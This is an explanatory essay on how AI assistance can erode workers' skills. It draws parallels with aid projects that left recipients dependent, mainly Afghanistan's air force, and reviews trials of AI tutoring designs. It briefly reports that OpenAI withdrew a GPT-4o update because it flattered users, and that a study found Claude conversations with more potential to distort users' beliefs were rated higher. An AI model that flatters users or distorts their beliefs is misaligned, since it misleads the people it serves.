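Caosun and Aral's "augmentation trap" covers both a worker's output and what the worker can do alone. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) describe it as closely related to their own model. In both, more AI help can erode skill and so lower output in the long run, and workers can split into a skilled group and an unskilled one.

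Aouad and colleagues' version depends on how much effort the worker makes. Suppose a worker is content with a report that takes 10 units of input, of which skill supplies 4, AI supplies 2 and effort supplies 4. If a better AI supplies 5, the worker needs only 1 unit of effort. The report is no worse, but the worker learns much less from writing it.

This can reduce a firm's output even though AI helps every worker at their current level of skill. In a hypothetical firm, half the staff are skilled and produce 12 reports a month each, while the rest produce 8, so the average is 10. AI raises the figures to 13 and 9. If only a fifth of the staff are still skilled some years later, the average will be 9.8. A short trial would have measured the extra report per worker but not the later fall in the share of skilled staff.

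In Caosun and Aral's model, which leaves out effort, workers diverge because of how skill and AI combine to produce output. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the split can appear when skilled workers handle the AI's mistakes better and so have more reason to make an effort. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, two identical people can end up far apart just because one delegated slightly more at the start. Teaching people to spot AI errors might therefore prevent the split in the second model, while restricting AI early in a career might prevent it in the third.

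Huang and Vishnoi suggest that an employer could look for a threshold by giving people occasional tasks without AI, recording how much they delegate the rest of the time, and checking whether those who start on opposite sides of the estimated threshold move further apart. This could mislead, as in the argument over cow prices, because staff who start with more skill may also have better managers or easier cases. A more convincing study would give staff periods of practice of randomly chosen lengths and test them a year or two later. If there is a threshold, the gains from short periods should have faded by then, while the gains from long ones should have grown.

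## Why capacity building often leaves dependence behind

Capacity building is aid that aims to make people and organisations better at their own work, usually through training, advice or new procedures. If it succeeds, they need less help afterwards. But a ministry can work with foreign advisers for twenty years and still depend on them. One reason, suggested by the models of delegation to AI, is that whoever does the work gets the practice. Aid researchers have described several others, and most of these were present in the Afghan air force before it broke down in 2021.

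### When advisers do the job themselves

*Towards reimagined technical assistance* (Nastase, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) describes three roles for an outside adviser. A doer performs the government's work, a partner adds specialist knowledge to work that the government leads, and a facilitator helps officials find and fix their own problems. Hiring a doer makes sense for an urgent or one-off job, such as building a computer system that a ministry will then run. But if nobody makes the purpose clear, advisers can end up regulating an industry or running a service indefinitely. A contract may also promise training for local staff, but the training is easy to neglect when the work gets done without it.

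Advisers can do good work without making the organisation they advise much more capable. Oxford Policy Management's *Developing Capacity?* (2006) evaluated advice that Britain funded for finance ministries, tax authorities and similar bodies in Ghana, Kenya, South Africa and Zambia, mostly between 1999 and 2004. The advisers generally produced what they had promised, but most projects lacked an explanation of how this would build capacity, and the gains in capacity were limited. Some of the work was still worthwhile. For example, modest spending helped Zambia qualify for debt relief, which a government does not need to do every year. Many of the projects were also small and not intended to build capacity, so the evaluators were partly judging them against an aim the projects did not have.

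Donors sometimes send advisers out of habit. Australia's aid agency, AusAID, reviewed 952 adviser posts and decided to phase out 257 of them over two years (*Joint Adviser Review Report*, 2011). Some of those advisers had finished their work or soon would, but others were doing jobs for which a different kind of aid would have worked better. The agency wanted to stop using advisers as its default response.

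### Institutions that work only on paper

A government can pass a procurement law and open an anti-corruption office within a year, but it may take decades before either changes how officials behave. *Capability Traps?* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2010) argues that governments often copy the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere, which hides the failure of their own. The paper calls this isomorphic mimicry, a term from evolutionary theory for animals protecting themselves by looking like something else. GSDRC's *Fragile states stuck in a capability trap* points out that donors encourage this mimicry when they count a change in the law as a success.

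The United States spent nearly $90 billion on Afghanistan's army, air force and police between 2002 and 2021. According to *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, a US government watchdog, the US military reported in 2005 that Afghanistan had 34,000 trained police officers. Only 3,900 had taken the basic eight-week course, and the rest had taken a two-week one. American police recruits get an average of 21 weeks.

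The idea of mimicry is easy to overuse, because every new institution starts by copying something, and some later begin to work. Like the four conditions for lasting activities, the label is also easier to apply after a failure than before one. In practice, this means checking whether the police are solving crimes rather than whether they have certificates.

Donors can also ask too much of a new institution too soon. Pritchett and colleagues call this premature load bearing and argue that it can weaken the abilities an institution already has. Their later paper, *Looking Like a State* (2013), adds that it disrupts local learning and undermines political support for reform. In 2006 American officials told the Afghan government that they would withhold money unless the police grew from 60,000 to 82,000. The next year the army cut its basic training from 14 weeks to 10, and in 2008 the two governments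 agreed to expand the army from 75,000 to 134,000. The Taliban were gaining strength, so waiting until recruits were better trained would also have been dangerous.

The best Afghan units eventually had to make up for weaker ones. The commandos carried supplies for missions of up to 72 hours, but as ordinary units lost air support, their commanders kept commandos in the field for longer and used them to guard checkpoints. SIGAR reports that this left the commandos less time to rest and repair their equipment, which they needed to stay effective.

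### Skills that people cannot use at work

Training often fails because nothing changes in the trainee's workplace. A newly trained budget analyst, for instance, is of little use in a ministry that promotes people by seniority and doesn't follow its budget. Oxford Policy Management treats an organisation's capacity as a combination of its staff's skills, how managers organise them, and the rules and incentives they work under. In three of the four African countries it studied, stalled civil service reform was the main reason advice did little to build capacity.

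Kenya's health volunteers could no longer use their training when they could not replace their scales. In Afghanistan, American programmes had trained 509 pilots by May 2020, but only 298 were in flying jobs, according to SIGAR's *Afghan Air Forces* (2022). Training the other 211 had cost at least $168 million. Some may have had desk jobs and some may have left, but the American command that advised the air force did not keep track.

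People also forget what they learn in a classroom if they don't practise it. Lindsey Moore, a former USAID economist, used an AI system to analyse the agency's archive of evaluations before the agency closed in 2025. She reports in Stanford Social Innovation Review that skills from workshops often faded once people went home, while coaching and repeated practice changed what they did. In a Ugandan project in the early 1990s, for example, midwives graduated only after performing each emergency procedure correctly several times under supervision. But most of the evaluations took place when projects ended, as Moore notes, so they are better evidence that workshops failed than that coaching had lasting effects. Moore founded the company that makes the AI system, so she has an interest in showing that it found something useful.

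### The Afghan air force

American and allied advisers began rebuilding Afghanistan's air force in 2007, and from 2010 the United States spent $8.5 billion on it and on a smaller air wing for special forces. The air force was the Afghan government's greatest advantage over the Taliban. As the Taliban cut more roads, soldiers in remote bases also came to rely on it for ammunition, food and evacuation of the wounded.

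Afghan mechanics were good at maintaining the Mi-17, a Russian-built helicopter they had known for years. In 2017 American advisers expected them to be doing all of the maintenance by 2019, and by March 2020 they were doing 95 per cent of it. But the US Defense Department had already begun to replace the Mi-17 with the more complex American Black Hawk, partly because sanctions on Russia made spare parts hard to get. According to SIGAR, the change delayed the air force's self-sufficiency until 2030 at the earliest.

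Contractors did all the maintenance on the Black Hawks, although 152 Afghans officially held jobs as Black Hawk mechanics in September 2019. The contracts for many aircraft required the contractors to teach Afghan mechanics. But the army needed aircraft for combat every day, so the contractors concentrated on repairs. A standard course for mechanics took about 900 hours, and the Afghans got 600. They were due to get the other 300 at a centre in Kabul, which opened late and then paused because of the pandemic. SIGAR also found no formal training for the 86 per cent of air force posts in support jobs such as logistics and personnel.

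In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban to withdraw all its troops and contractors within 14 months. In January 2021 the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction sent the Defense Department an audit that recommended a plan for maintaining the Afghan military's aircraft if the contractors left. The three military commands responsible agreed. That month, American advisers judged that none of the aircraft would stay combat-ready for more than a few months without the contractors, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces*.

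After the contractors left in May and June 2021, they could advise Afghan mechanics only by video or phone. Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general, told SIGAR that 60 per cent of the Black Hawks were out of action within months and that neither government had a plan to repair them. Soldiers in isolated bases ran out of ammunition, or died because nobody could fly them to a hospital. The Taliban reached Kabul on 15 August.

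Afghanistan's president, Ashraf Ghani, may not have known how much his forces depended on the United States. One unnamed senior official told SIGAR that when the army or air force reported carrying out 95 per cent of operations independently, Ghani thought this included supplies, maintenance and intelligence, although it meant only that Afghans were doing the fighting. The Americans' own assessments were also misleading. During the handover of security, the highest rating an Afghan unit could receive was "independent with advisors".

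### Did dependence cause the collapse?

The air force's dependence on contractors explains why its aircraft stopped flying. It is harder to say how much this dependence explains the whole army's collapse, because several other things went wrong at the same time.

President Joe Biden blamed the troops, saying they lacked the will to fight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Afghan Army Collapsed Under Taliban's Pressure* describes soldiers who made deals, surrendered or went home because they thought the cause was hopeless, but adds that the commandos fought hard nearly to the end. Low morale is hard to separate from poor supplies. Taliban fighters sent village elders to tell soldiers that no reinforcements were coming, which was often true. In the northern city of Kunduz, government troops told a resident they had run out of bread.

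Afghan leaders made the situation worse. The Combating Terrorism Center reports that Ghani rejected advice in late 2020 to pull the army back from scattered checkpoints to places it could defend. He agreed only in late July 2021, after the Taliban had taken at least 144 more districts. Commanders had also been stealing soldiers' pay and selling their fuel. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Afghan Army* argues that the collapse was the last stage of a two-decade institutional failure.

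American air support had also fallen sharply. The United States carried out 7,423 airstrikes in 2019 but only 1,631 in 2020, and nearly half of those came before it signed the agreement with the Taliban. Even an air force that could maintain all its own aircraft would have struggled to make up the difference.

The order of events suggests that broken aircraft sped up the collapse but did not start it. The government had been losing ground for years, controlling 217 of 407 districts in November 2017 and 129 in April 2021. Soldiers began surrendering bases in early May 2021, when the contractors had only just started to leave, so the first surrenders probably had more to do with feeling abandoned than with broken aircraft. The air force and commandos wore out during June, and the Taliban advanced faster from the middle of that month. If the aircraft had kept flying, the cities might have held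 out longer, but the army would still have had the same leaders and corruption.

SIGAR's account has gaps because the Defense and State Departments denied the agency access to their staff and mostly declined to answer its questions. It therefore relied heavily on former Afghan officials, who had reasons to blame the Americans. The Afghanistan War Commission, which Congress set up to study the whole war, is due to publish its final report in August 2027.

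### Why these failures keep happening

Donors usually have to show results before a project closes, even though in the food aid projects, results at closure were a poor guide to what lasted. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, quoted in Devpolicy Blog's *Confronting capability traps* (2011), point out that donors find it easier to count money spent and reforms adopted than to wait and see what a ministry can do. Some donor organisations also promote staff more for expanding the number of projects in a country than for what those projects achieve, according to Nastase and colleagues.

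In Afghanistan, the United States needed victories before it could bring its troops home. American soldiers were better at winning them, so they often led the missions, and the Afghans got less experience. Corruption was another reason for Americans to do the work themselves. American officials worried about theft, so US-funded contractors ran the computer system that listed the Afghan army's supplies and limited Afghan access to it. After the contractors left, Afghan officials could hardly use the system and did not know what was in their own depots.

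The contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft had little to gain from making themselves unnecessary. In the 2020 financial year, the United States set aside $705 million for contractors to support the aircraft. There is no evidence that they held back training to protect their income. Training could be neglected without any such intent, because a commander would notice a grounded helicopter the same day but might not notice for years that a mechanic had learned nothing. Defense officials said that newer contracts addressed the conflict between repairs and training, but they did not provide those contracts to SIGAR.

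Recipients may also have good reason to wait for more help, a problem the economist James Buchanan called the Samaritan's dilemma in 1975. Suppose having auditors is worth 10 to a ministry and training its own would cost 4, for a net gain of 6. If the ministry trains nobody, it gains 10 if a donor sends auditors and nothing otherwise. Waiting is therefore the better choice whenever the ministry thinks the chance of a donor sending them is above 60 per cent. The donor can threaten not to help, but the ministry will ignore the threat if it knows that the donor would rather send auditors than leave its money unaudited.

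Afghan leaders seem to have made this kind of bet. A senior State Department official told SIGAR that for a long time they did not believe the United States would really withdraw. They had some reason to doubt it, since President Barack Obama had already postponed a withdrawal after Taliban advances in 2015. Donors have often failed to leave on time elsewhere, too. In Mersie (2025), *From 'aid trap' to 'brutal' cuts*, the analyst Ebenezer Obadare says that African governments are repeatedly expected to take over in five or seven years but never do.

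The dilemma explains only part of what happened to the air force. Afghanistan could not have trained enough Black Hawk mechanics in the 14 months after the agreement, however seriously it took the deadline, but it could have started planning for a war without them.

### Paying for results and letting local people lead

If donors and contractors respond to incentives, one remedy is to pay for what they achieve. A large study in Rwanda, published by Paul Basinga and colleagues in 2011, supports this. It compared clinics that received payments linked to the care they provided with clinics that received the same amount of money without conditions. The linked payments increased the number of women giving birth in clinics by 23 per cent and also increased preventive visits for young children. But they did not increase the share of children who were fully immunised or of women who completed four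 check-ups during pregnancy.

Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer studied such payments in a randomised trial in Kenya, where primary school teachers could win prizes if their pupils did well in certain exams. Scores rose in those exams but not in others. Teachers held more sessions to prepare pupils for the exams, but they did not come to school more often or change how they taught. Similarly, a donor that paid an air force contractor for every mechanic who passed a test might get many mechanics who could pass the test but could not repair aircraft on their own. It would do better to pay for aircraft that Afghans had repaired and flown without help, though a contractor would charge more to take on the risk that they might fail.

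Another approach is to let local officials choose the problem and try out solutions while outsiders facilitate. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews have promoted a version of this called problem-driven iterative adaptation. For example, a ministry might start with late payment of rural teachers, try a fix in one district, and change it after a month if it doesn't work. This makes it harder to mistake form for function, because officials can check whether the teachers were paid on time.

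There is some evidence for giving local people control. Oxford Policy Management found that long-term advisers worked best when the organisation they were helping saw itself as managing them. Moore's review of the USAID archive gives examples of village water and solar systems that lasted when residents set the charges and trained local technicians. But an organisation that can manage foreign advisers well may already be more capable than most. Nastase and colleagues, who favour such methods, say there is not yet solid evidence that they work. They also warn that officials in a poor ministry may have no time to analyse problems and may therefore prefer an adviser who arrives with a solution.

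### Who gains from continued reliance on AI?

The failures of capacity building could all occur with AI, though this is an inference from aid. A bank might require an employee to approve every loan that its AI recommends. The employee has only nominal control if they could not have assessed the loans alone or have too many to check. The bank could still truthfully say that people make all its lending decisions, and its directors could misunderstand this as badly as Ghani reportedly misunderstood the 95 per cent figure.

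Paying people to stay alert gets harder as AI improves. Singh and colleagues cite a model by Bastani and Cachon in which the incentives become so expensive that a firm may prefer a less reliable AI. Suppose a reviewer gets $2 for each AI error they catch. If the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, the reviewer can earn $100. If it makes only one, the firm would have to pay $100 for catching that error to offer the same reward.

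AI providers earn money from continued use. A provider that charges per task earns more when people delegate more, while one that charges a flat monthly fee may lose money on heavy users but still needs them to renew. Both can make people dependent without intending to. Like the aircraft contractors, they serve customers who can see at once whether the work is done but can't easily tell whether anyone has learned from it. A product that teaches well could still attract customers, especially schools, if they could compare what pupils can do after using different products.

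Gary Becker argued in 1962 that in a competitive market a firm gains nothing from paying to teach skills that workers can take elsewhere, because it must then raise their wages to match what rivals would offer. Workers would have to pay for the training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learned, which is difficult where firms set standard pay for each grade. Real labour markets are less competitive than Becker assumed, and Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke later showed that firms may pay for such training when wages rise more slowly than skill.

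Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling, and more than 60 per cent expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. These are leaders' opinions, as the survey did not test anyone's skills. Some employers are worried enough to act. Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to work out how to frame a problem before they use AI.

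Users often prefer speed even when they know the downside. Singh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Poulidis and others in which learners asked for too much help although they knew it would harm them in the long run. This is some evidence for the earlier conjecture that warnings about deskilling will not be enough.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about reliance

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, says that Claude should not try to increase people's reliance on it. The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and notes that some people who ask for help with code want to learn to write it and others do not. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is mainly concerned with emotional dependence. It tells models not to encourage users to isolate themselves or treat AI as a replacement for other people.

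These aims are reasonable but hard to apply to skill. Someone who wants a spreadsheet fixed rarely says whether they hope to fix the next one alone. Neither document sets a target for what users should be able to do without AI. Both companies offer tutoring features, but users generally have to choose them.

There is little public evidence about how well the companies follow their guidelines. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. The company acted within days, but only after users had complained. It explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. An aid agency makes much the same mistake when it judges a project on the day it closes.

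A study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published in January 2026, points to the same difficulty. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand, but the potential for harm had increased over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of it. The study did not measure skill. But if people also prefer answers that teach them less, a company that trains its models on user ratings could increase reliance without meaning to.

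A school or employer could give providers a different incentive by holding back part of the fee until its pupils or staff had taken a test without AI some months later. Nobody seems to have tried this on a large scale, and the Kenyan exam prizes suggest that providers would teach to the test. The school or employer could make that harder by changing the tasks each time and keeping them secret until the day of the test.

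## Designing AI assistance that builds skill

Foreign advisers who did a ministry's work often left its staff no better at doing it themselves. AI designers have more ways to avoid this, because they can set when the software helps and how much of the task it does. The evidence on which of these choices build skill is uneven, and comes from recent chatbot trials, studies of older teaching software, and laboratory tasks.

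### Trying the task first

A system can require people to attempt a task before it helps. A doctor might, for example, have to enter a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The doctor then gets practice and can see where the two diagnoses differ. Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur reviewed 53 studies in 2021 and found that students generally learned more when they tried problems before a lesson rather than after it. But a lesson always followed the attempt in these studies, so an attempt without a good explanation afterwards might teach much less.

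*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray et al., 2026) reports a trial of AI tools that instructors designed for their own courses. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. Students scored higher on exams taken without AI, but the instructors combined many features, so the trial can't show how much requiring attempts contributed.

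Making people wait for help may not be enough. In an experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam, some could use an AI tutor throughout, while others had to read on their own first. Those who had to wait scored 0.21 standard deviations lower, a drop that would take a student from the middle of a class to about the 42nd percentile. Once they had access, they tended to send questions in intense bursts, which seems to have disrupted their studying. Reading is also different from attempting a problem. Unlocking help once a person has written something down might work better than unlocking it after twenty minutes, but the experiment didn't test this.

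People also dislike having to think before they accept an AI's suggestion. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that made people do this, for example by asking for their own decision first. People followed fewer wrong suggestions, but gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error most. The experiment didn't measure what people learned.

First judgements can take a lot of time. An insurance assessor who spends four minutes on one for each of 30 claims a day uses two hours, so an employer might require them for only a few claims.

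### Hints or answers

In the Turkish school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, only the pupils with the open chatbot did worse than their classmates once the AI was taken away. That chatbot worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and would solve a problem if a pupil asked. The guided tutor had instructions to give hints instead, and teachers had given it the correct solution to each problem, common mistakes and advice on responding to them.

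The guided tutor differed from the open chatbot both in withholding answers and in having the correct ones. The open chatbot often got the practice problems wrong, so some of the harm may have come from its errors. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but better accuracy would remove only part of the problem because they could still do the pupils' work for them.

Direct answers don't always hurt learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, and gave some of them an ordinary chatbot to use. Those with the chatbot scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI, and the gain persisted a week later. The quality of their essays changed little. This may be because a clear answer about an unfamiliar topic contains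 what the student needs to learn, whereas being given the answer to an equation replaces the practice of solving it.

For decisions at work, an AI could give the relevant considerations and leave the conclusion to the user. Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina reported in 2022 that people learned about nutrition when an AI gave them only an explanation and they had to decide for themselves, but not when it also recommended an answer.

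Hints take longer than answers, and some people lose patience with them. It can also be hard to stop a chatbot from giving answers. One instructor in the trial by Li and colleagues rewrote the chatbot's instructions several times, but it kept answering the questions meant for class discussion.

### Fading the help

Fading means reducing help as skill grows, much as an aid agency does in a staged withdrawal. In a statistics course, the first problem might come with every step worked out. The second would leave the last step to the student, the third the last two, and so on until the student does the whole problem. Alexander Renkl, Robert Atkinson and colleagues found in 2002 that students solved similar problems better after this kind of fading than after alternating between complete examples and unaided problems.

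Fading can also help people remember. In experiments that Carolee Winstein and Richard Schmidt published in 1990, people learned an arm movement. Some got feedback after every attempt, while others got it after only half, often at first and rarely by the end. When both groups were tested without feedback a day later, the second group did better. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues have shown that detailed guidance can help beginners but hold back people who already know the material.

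These studies predate today's chatbots, and trials of fading in chatbots are hard to find. The main difficulty is knowing when to reduce the help, because an AI that judged people only by their results with hints would withdraw the hints too early. In Wu and colleagues' puzzle study, predictions based on people's results with AI overestimated how well they would do alone.

A safer system would regularly set problems without hints and use only those results to decide how much help to give. It might remove one level of hints after four correct answers out of five, and restore it after two wrong answers in a row. People would be somewhat less accurate without hints, so a hospital should use past cases rather than current patients. The system would also have to keep a record of each person's mistakes, which employees may not want their managers to see.

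### What a request for help costs

In the puzzle study, people seemed to ask for less help when each request cost more. A designer can also make requests take more time or effort, for instance by asking users to describe what they have tried.

But charging for help can make things worse if people already ask for too little. In a Tennessee trial, pupils could get free help from an AI tutor with one click. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report in *One Click Away* that the typical pupil messaged the tutor in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Asking a useful question takes effort even when help is free, and only 14.5 per cent of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

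It may therefore be better to give hints on request but require learners to do something in return for a full answer, such as solving another problem of the same kind. The extra problem would restore some of the practice they missed by getting the answer. This suggestion has not been tested. Pupils using older tutoring software often clicked quickly through the hints until the last one gave the answer, so the hints would need to stop short of it.

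Designers can also make help compulsory. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in one Tennessee county. The experiment varied whether pupils had an AI tutor, whether they had to use it after a mistake, and whether they had to get three questions right in a row. The three-in-a-row rule alone did not improve later test results. Results were most encouraging when AI help was part of that routine, but the gains were only marginally significant and were mostly on material the pupils had already practised.

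### Explaining and checking the result

A system can show an answer and then ask the user to explain why it is right. Kiran Bisra and colleagues combined 64 studies in 2018 and found that prompting people to explain material to themselves improved learning by about half a standard deviation on average. In a geometry program that Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger tested in 2002, students who had to name the rule behind each step understood the subject better than those who only gave answers, though each problem took them longer. Students can now ask a second chatbot to write the explanation, so a teacher may need to hear it in person.

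Checking AI output is harder to turn into practice, because most of it is correct and a reviewer can approve it without reading it. An employer could plant known errors and tell staff afterwards which ones they missed. Airport X-ray machines similarly add images of fictional weapons to scans of real bags. Planted errors would show whether staff were paying attention and could recognise an error, but not whether they could have done the work themselves. The employer would also need a reliable way to remove planted errors that nobody caught.

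### Study modes in current products

The largest AI companies have built some of these features into their general chatbots. In 2025 Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude, OpenAI a study mode for ChatGPT, and Google Guided Learning for Gemini. All three are meant to ask questions and guide users through problems step by step. OpenAI's version can also ask about a user's level and draw on earlier conversations, which could support a form of fading. Anthropic's coding tool has a learning setting that leaves some of the code for the user to write. Users can normally switch back to direct answers at any time.

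Guided Learning has the strongest published evidence, a randomised trial in Sierra Leone, but Google helped to run it. Independent trials of the ChatGPT and Claude modes are hard to find. The Tennessee pupils used Khanmigo, a more specialised AI tutor made by the education charity Khan Academy. The charity's founder, Sal Khan, writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that it did not design or run the Tennessee trial.

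### Three trials with different results

Three trials published in 2026 seem to give conflicting results on whether AI tutoring works. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* reports the trial in Sierra Leone, and Liu, Sweet and colleagues' *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* reports the one at the University of Maryland. The table gives effects in standard deviations.

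| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 pupils in 48 classes | Pupils behind in maths at 18 schools | 2,379 undergraduates with 30 instructors |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| How the AI helped | Mostly guiding questions | Hints, with answers withheld | Mostly direct answers |
| Use | 69% of pupils reached 12 hours | Typical pupil messaged it in 17% of sessions with a mistake | About 15% of students ever used it |
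| Outcome | Separate maths test | District's regular maths test | Final course grade |
| Effect | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 in sections of the same course, −0.29 overall |

The biggest difference is how much pupils used the AI. In Sierra Leone, teachers built it into half of their mathematics lessons. They introduced the topic, had pupils work in pairs with Gemini, led a discussion and summed up. Pupils asked for direct answers in only 5 per cent of conversations, and only 2.1 per cent of Gemini's messages gave a solution. Tests that an outside firm wrote and ran showed a gain that would move a pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile.

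The trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the lessons around it. Teachers in both groups had the same training, but only one group taught lessons in this form and had computers or tablets. Google and Fab AI call the teachers' contribution essential. They equate the gain with more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries, but that comparison also reflects how slowly pupils there usually progress. The true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half a standard deviation. The test came at the end of the eight weeks, so it has the same weakness as an aid project's endline.

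In Tennessee, the AI tutor was part of daily remedial sessions, but pupils chose whether to talk to it. About 39 per cent of their messages were bare answers to its questions, and 9 per cent were off-task, such as requests for jokes. One pupil told it to give them the answer because they had already got the question wrong. Oreopoulos and Low found gains similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI, so the exercises may account for most of the improvement. Khan prefers their estimate of 0.14 standard deviations for pupils who took part for a full year. That is a better measure of the whole programme's effect on participants, but it doesn't isolate the tutor's effect.

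The pupils in the two trials also differed. In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. The reported pattern implies a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil one standard deviation above average and about 0.06 for one equally far below. All the pupils in the Tennessee programme started out behind, and their gains were close to the lower figure. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the two trials' results are more consistent than their averages make them look. The comparison groups differed too, because many Tennessee pupils without Khanmigo were using other practice software.

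The Maryland result is the hardest to explain. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that hardly anyone used the tutor, and that about 40 per cent of those who did had only one session. If the entire drop of 0.29 standard deviations came from the 15 per cent who used it, each of them would have lost nearly two standard deviations. That would take an average student down to about the third percentile, which is not believable for a tool that many used only once.

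If the drop is real, something else must account for most of it. Liu, Sweet and colleagues found that students in the courses with the tutor participated much less in online activities such as discussions and quizzes, and they suggest that the tutor may have displaced this work. But too few students used the tutor for this to explain most of the drop either. Instructors might have taught differently because their courses had the tutor, or the 15 instructors with it might by chance have graded more strictly than the 15 without it. Final grades can also include homework that students did with other chatbots, so they measure unaided skill less well than a supervised exam does.

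The trial also provides little evidence about guided tutoring. The tutor gave direct answers unless an instructor changed the setting, and only two instructors had it in tutor mode at the end of the semester. About 74 per cent of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 per cent asked for feedback on their own work.

The trial by Li and colleagues found more encouraging results in universities. They randomly chose which classes got their instructor's AI tools first, and compared how much exam scores changed from earlier years. The tools included practice tutors, coaches that asked questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. In supervised exams without AI, scores rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. Almost all the courses were in applied science and mathematics, and their instructors had volunteered. The researchers left out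 classes whose exams could not prevent AI use, which was sensible for measuring unaided skill, but they decided this after the trial began.

AI's ability to teach is probably not the main obstacle. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. Those students had agreed to be tutored, while most of the Maryland students never opened the program.

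### Restoring a skill that has faded

The people in all these trials were still learning. Someone who already has a skill needs regular practice to keep it, and someone who has lost it needs to relearn it, which calls for a different design.

Frequent short practice seems to preserve skills well. In a 2019 trial, Anderson and colleagues had hospital staff practise cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) at different intervals. After a year, 58 per cent of those who practised monthly performed excellent CPR, compared with 15 per cent of those who practised once a year. The right interval depends on the skill. A 1998 review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that people lose mental skills faster than physical ones, and accuracy faster than speed. Diagnosis may therefore need more frequent practice than CPR.

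People usually relearn faster than they learned the first time. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, showed this in 1885 by memorising lists of meaningless syllables and relearning them later. Relearning a list took about a third less time after a day and about a fifth less after a month. He tested only himself, and memorising syllables is very different from exercising professional judgement, but the result gives some reason to expect that a lapsed expert will recover faster than a beginner learns.

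A relearning program should probably begin with a test, then have the person work through cases without help and get feedback after each one. Step-by-step hints suit a beginner but could slow down an expert who needs only a reminder. Someone who never had the skill would need the full course. AI could supply as many practice cases as a person wanted. In the trial by Li and colleagues, almost half of the students who said what they valued mentioned practice and exam preparation.

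No published study seems to show that an AI system has restored a skill that AI use had eroded. Such a study would first have to show that the skill had declined, which is still in dispute even for colonoscopy. It would also have to separate the effect of training from the effect of working without AI again, since people in the fake news study seemed to recover partly between sessions without any training. Researchers could divide people whose skill had declined into three groups. One would keep using AI as before, one would work without it, and one would work without it and also train with an AI tutor. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the tutor sped up recovery.

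### Will people turn these features off?

Many people will avoid these features even without an off switch. The Tennessee pupils could not make Khanmigo give answers, so most ignored it. Philip Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tutor was ready for a keen student but most students did not use it that way. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) found even lower use of an AI reading tutor in elementary schools. Nearly half of the children working without a human helper never used it, although their schools had set aside time for it.

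Changing the default setting has limited effect. In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. Defaults may matter more for the kind of help people get. Most Maryland instructors left the tutor set to give direct answers, so making guided help the default might have reached many more students. But some of them might then have switched to another chatbot, since limiting one product does little when others are easy to open.

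The objection is weakest where a teacher makes the AI part of the work. In Sierra Leone, most pupils used it for at least as long as the researchers had asked. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) describes an Arizona school district where teachers assigned problems on Goblins, a website with an AI tutor. Half of the 6,000 pupils solved at least two problems a week, though only 6 per cent used the site for half an hour a week. But more supervision doesn't guarantee more learning. In the reading trials, human helpers increased use by a few minutes a week without raising achievement.

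Teaching people how to use AI may also help. In another university experiment, guidance on using a course chatbot made students more likely to use it as a tutor and raised the share who passed the exam by 12 percentage points.

Adults at work have more freedom than pupils, and often have a good reason to want the answer. A lawyer who needs a train timetable gains nothing from a hint, but may want to stay good at drafting contracts and could ask for guided help only with those. Leaving the choice to the user is harder to defend for skills that other people depend on, such as recognising an overdose. For those skills, an employer would have to require some unaided work, whatever mode the AI was in.

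## Testing readiness and handing over in stages

An employer that wants staff to keep a skill has to decide when they are good enough to work without AI, how fast to reduce the help, and when to check on them again. Donors make similar decisions when they hand over clinics or vaccination programmes. Researchers closely followed the handover of Avahan, an HIV prevention programme in India that the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation started in 2003.

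### Three rounds of handover in India

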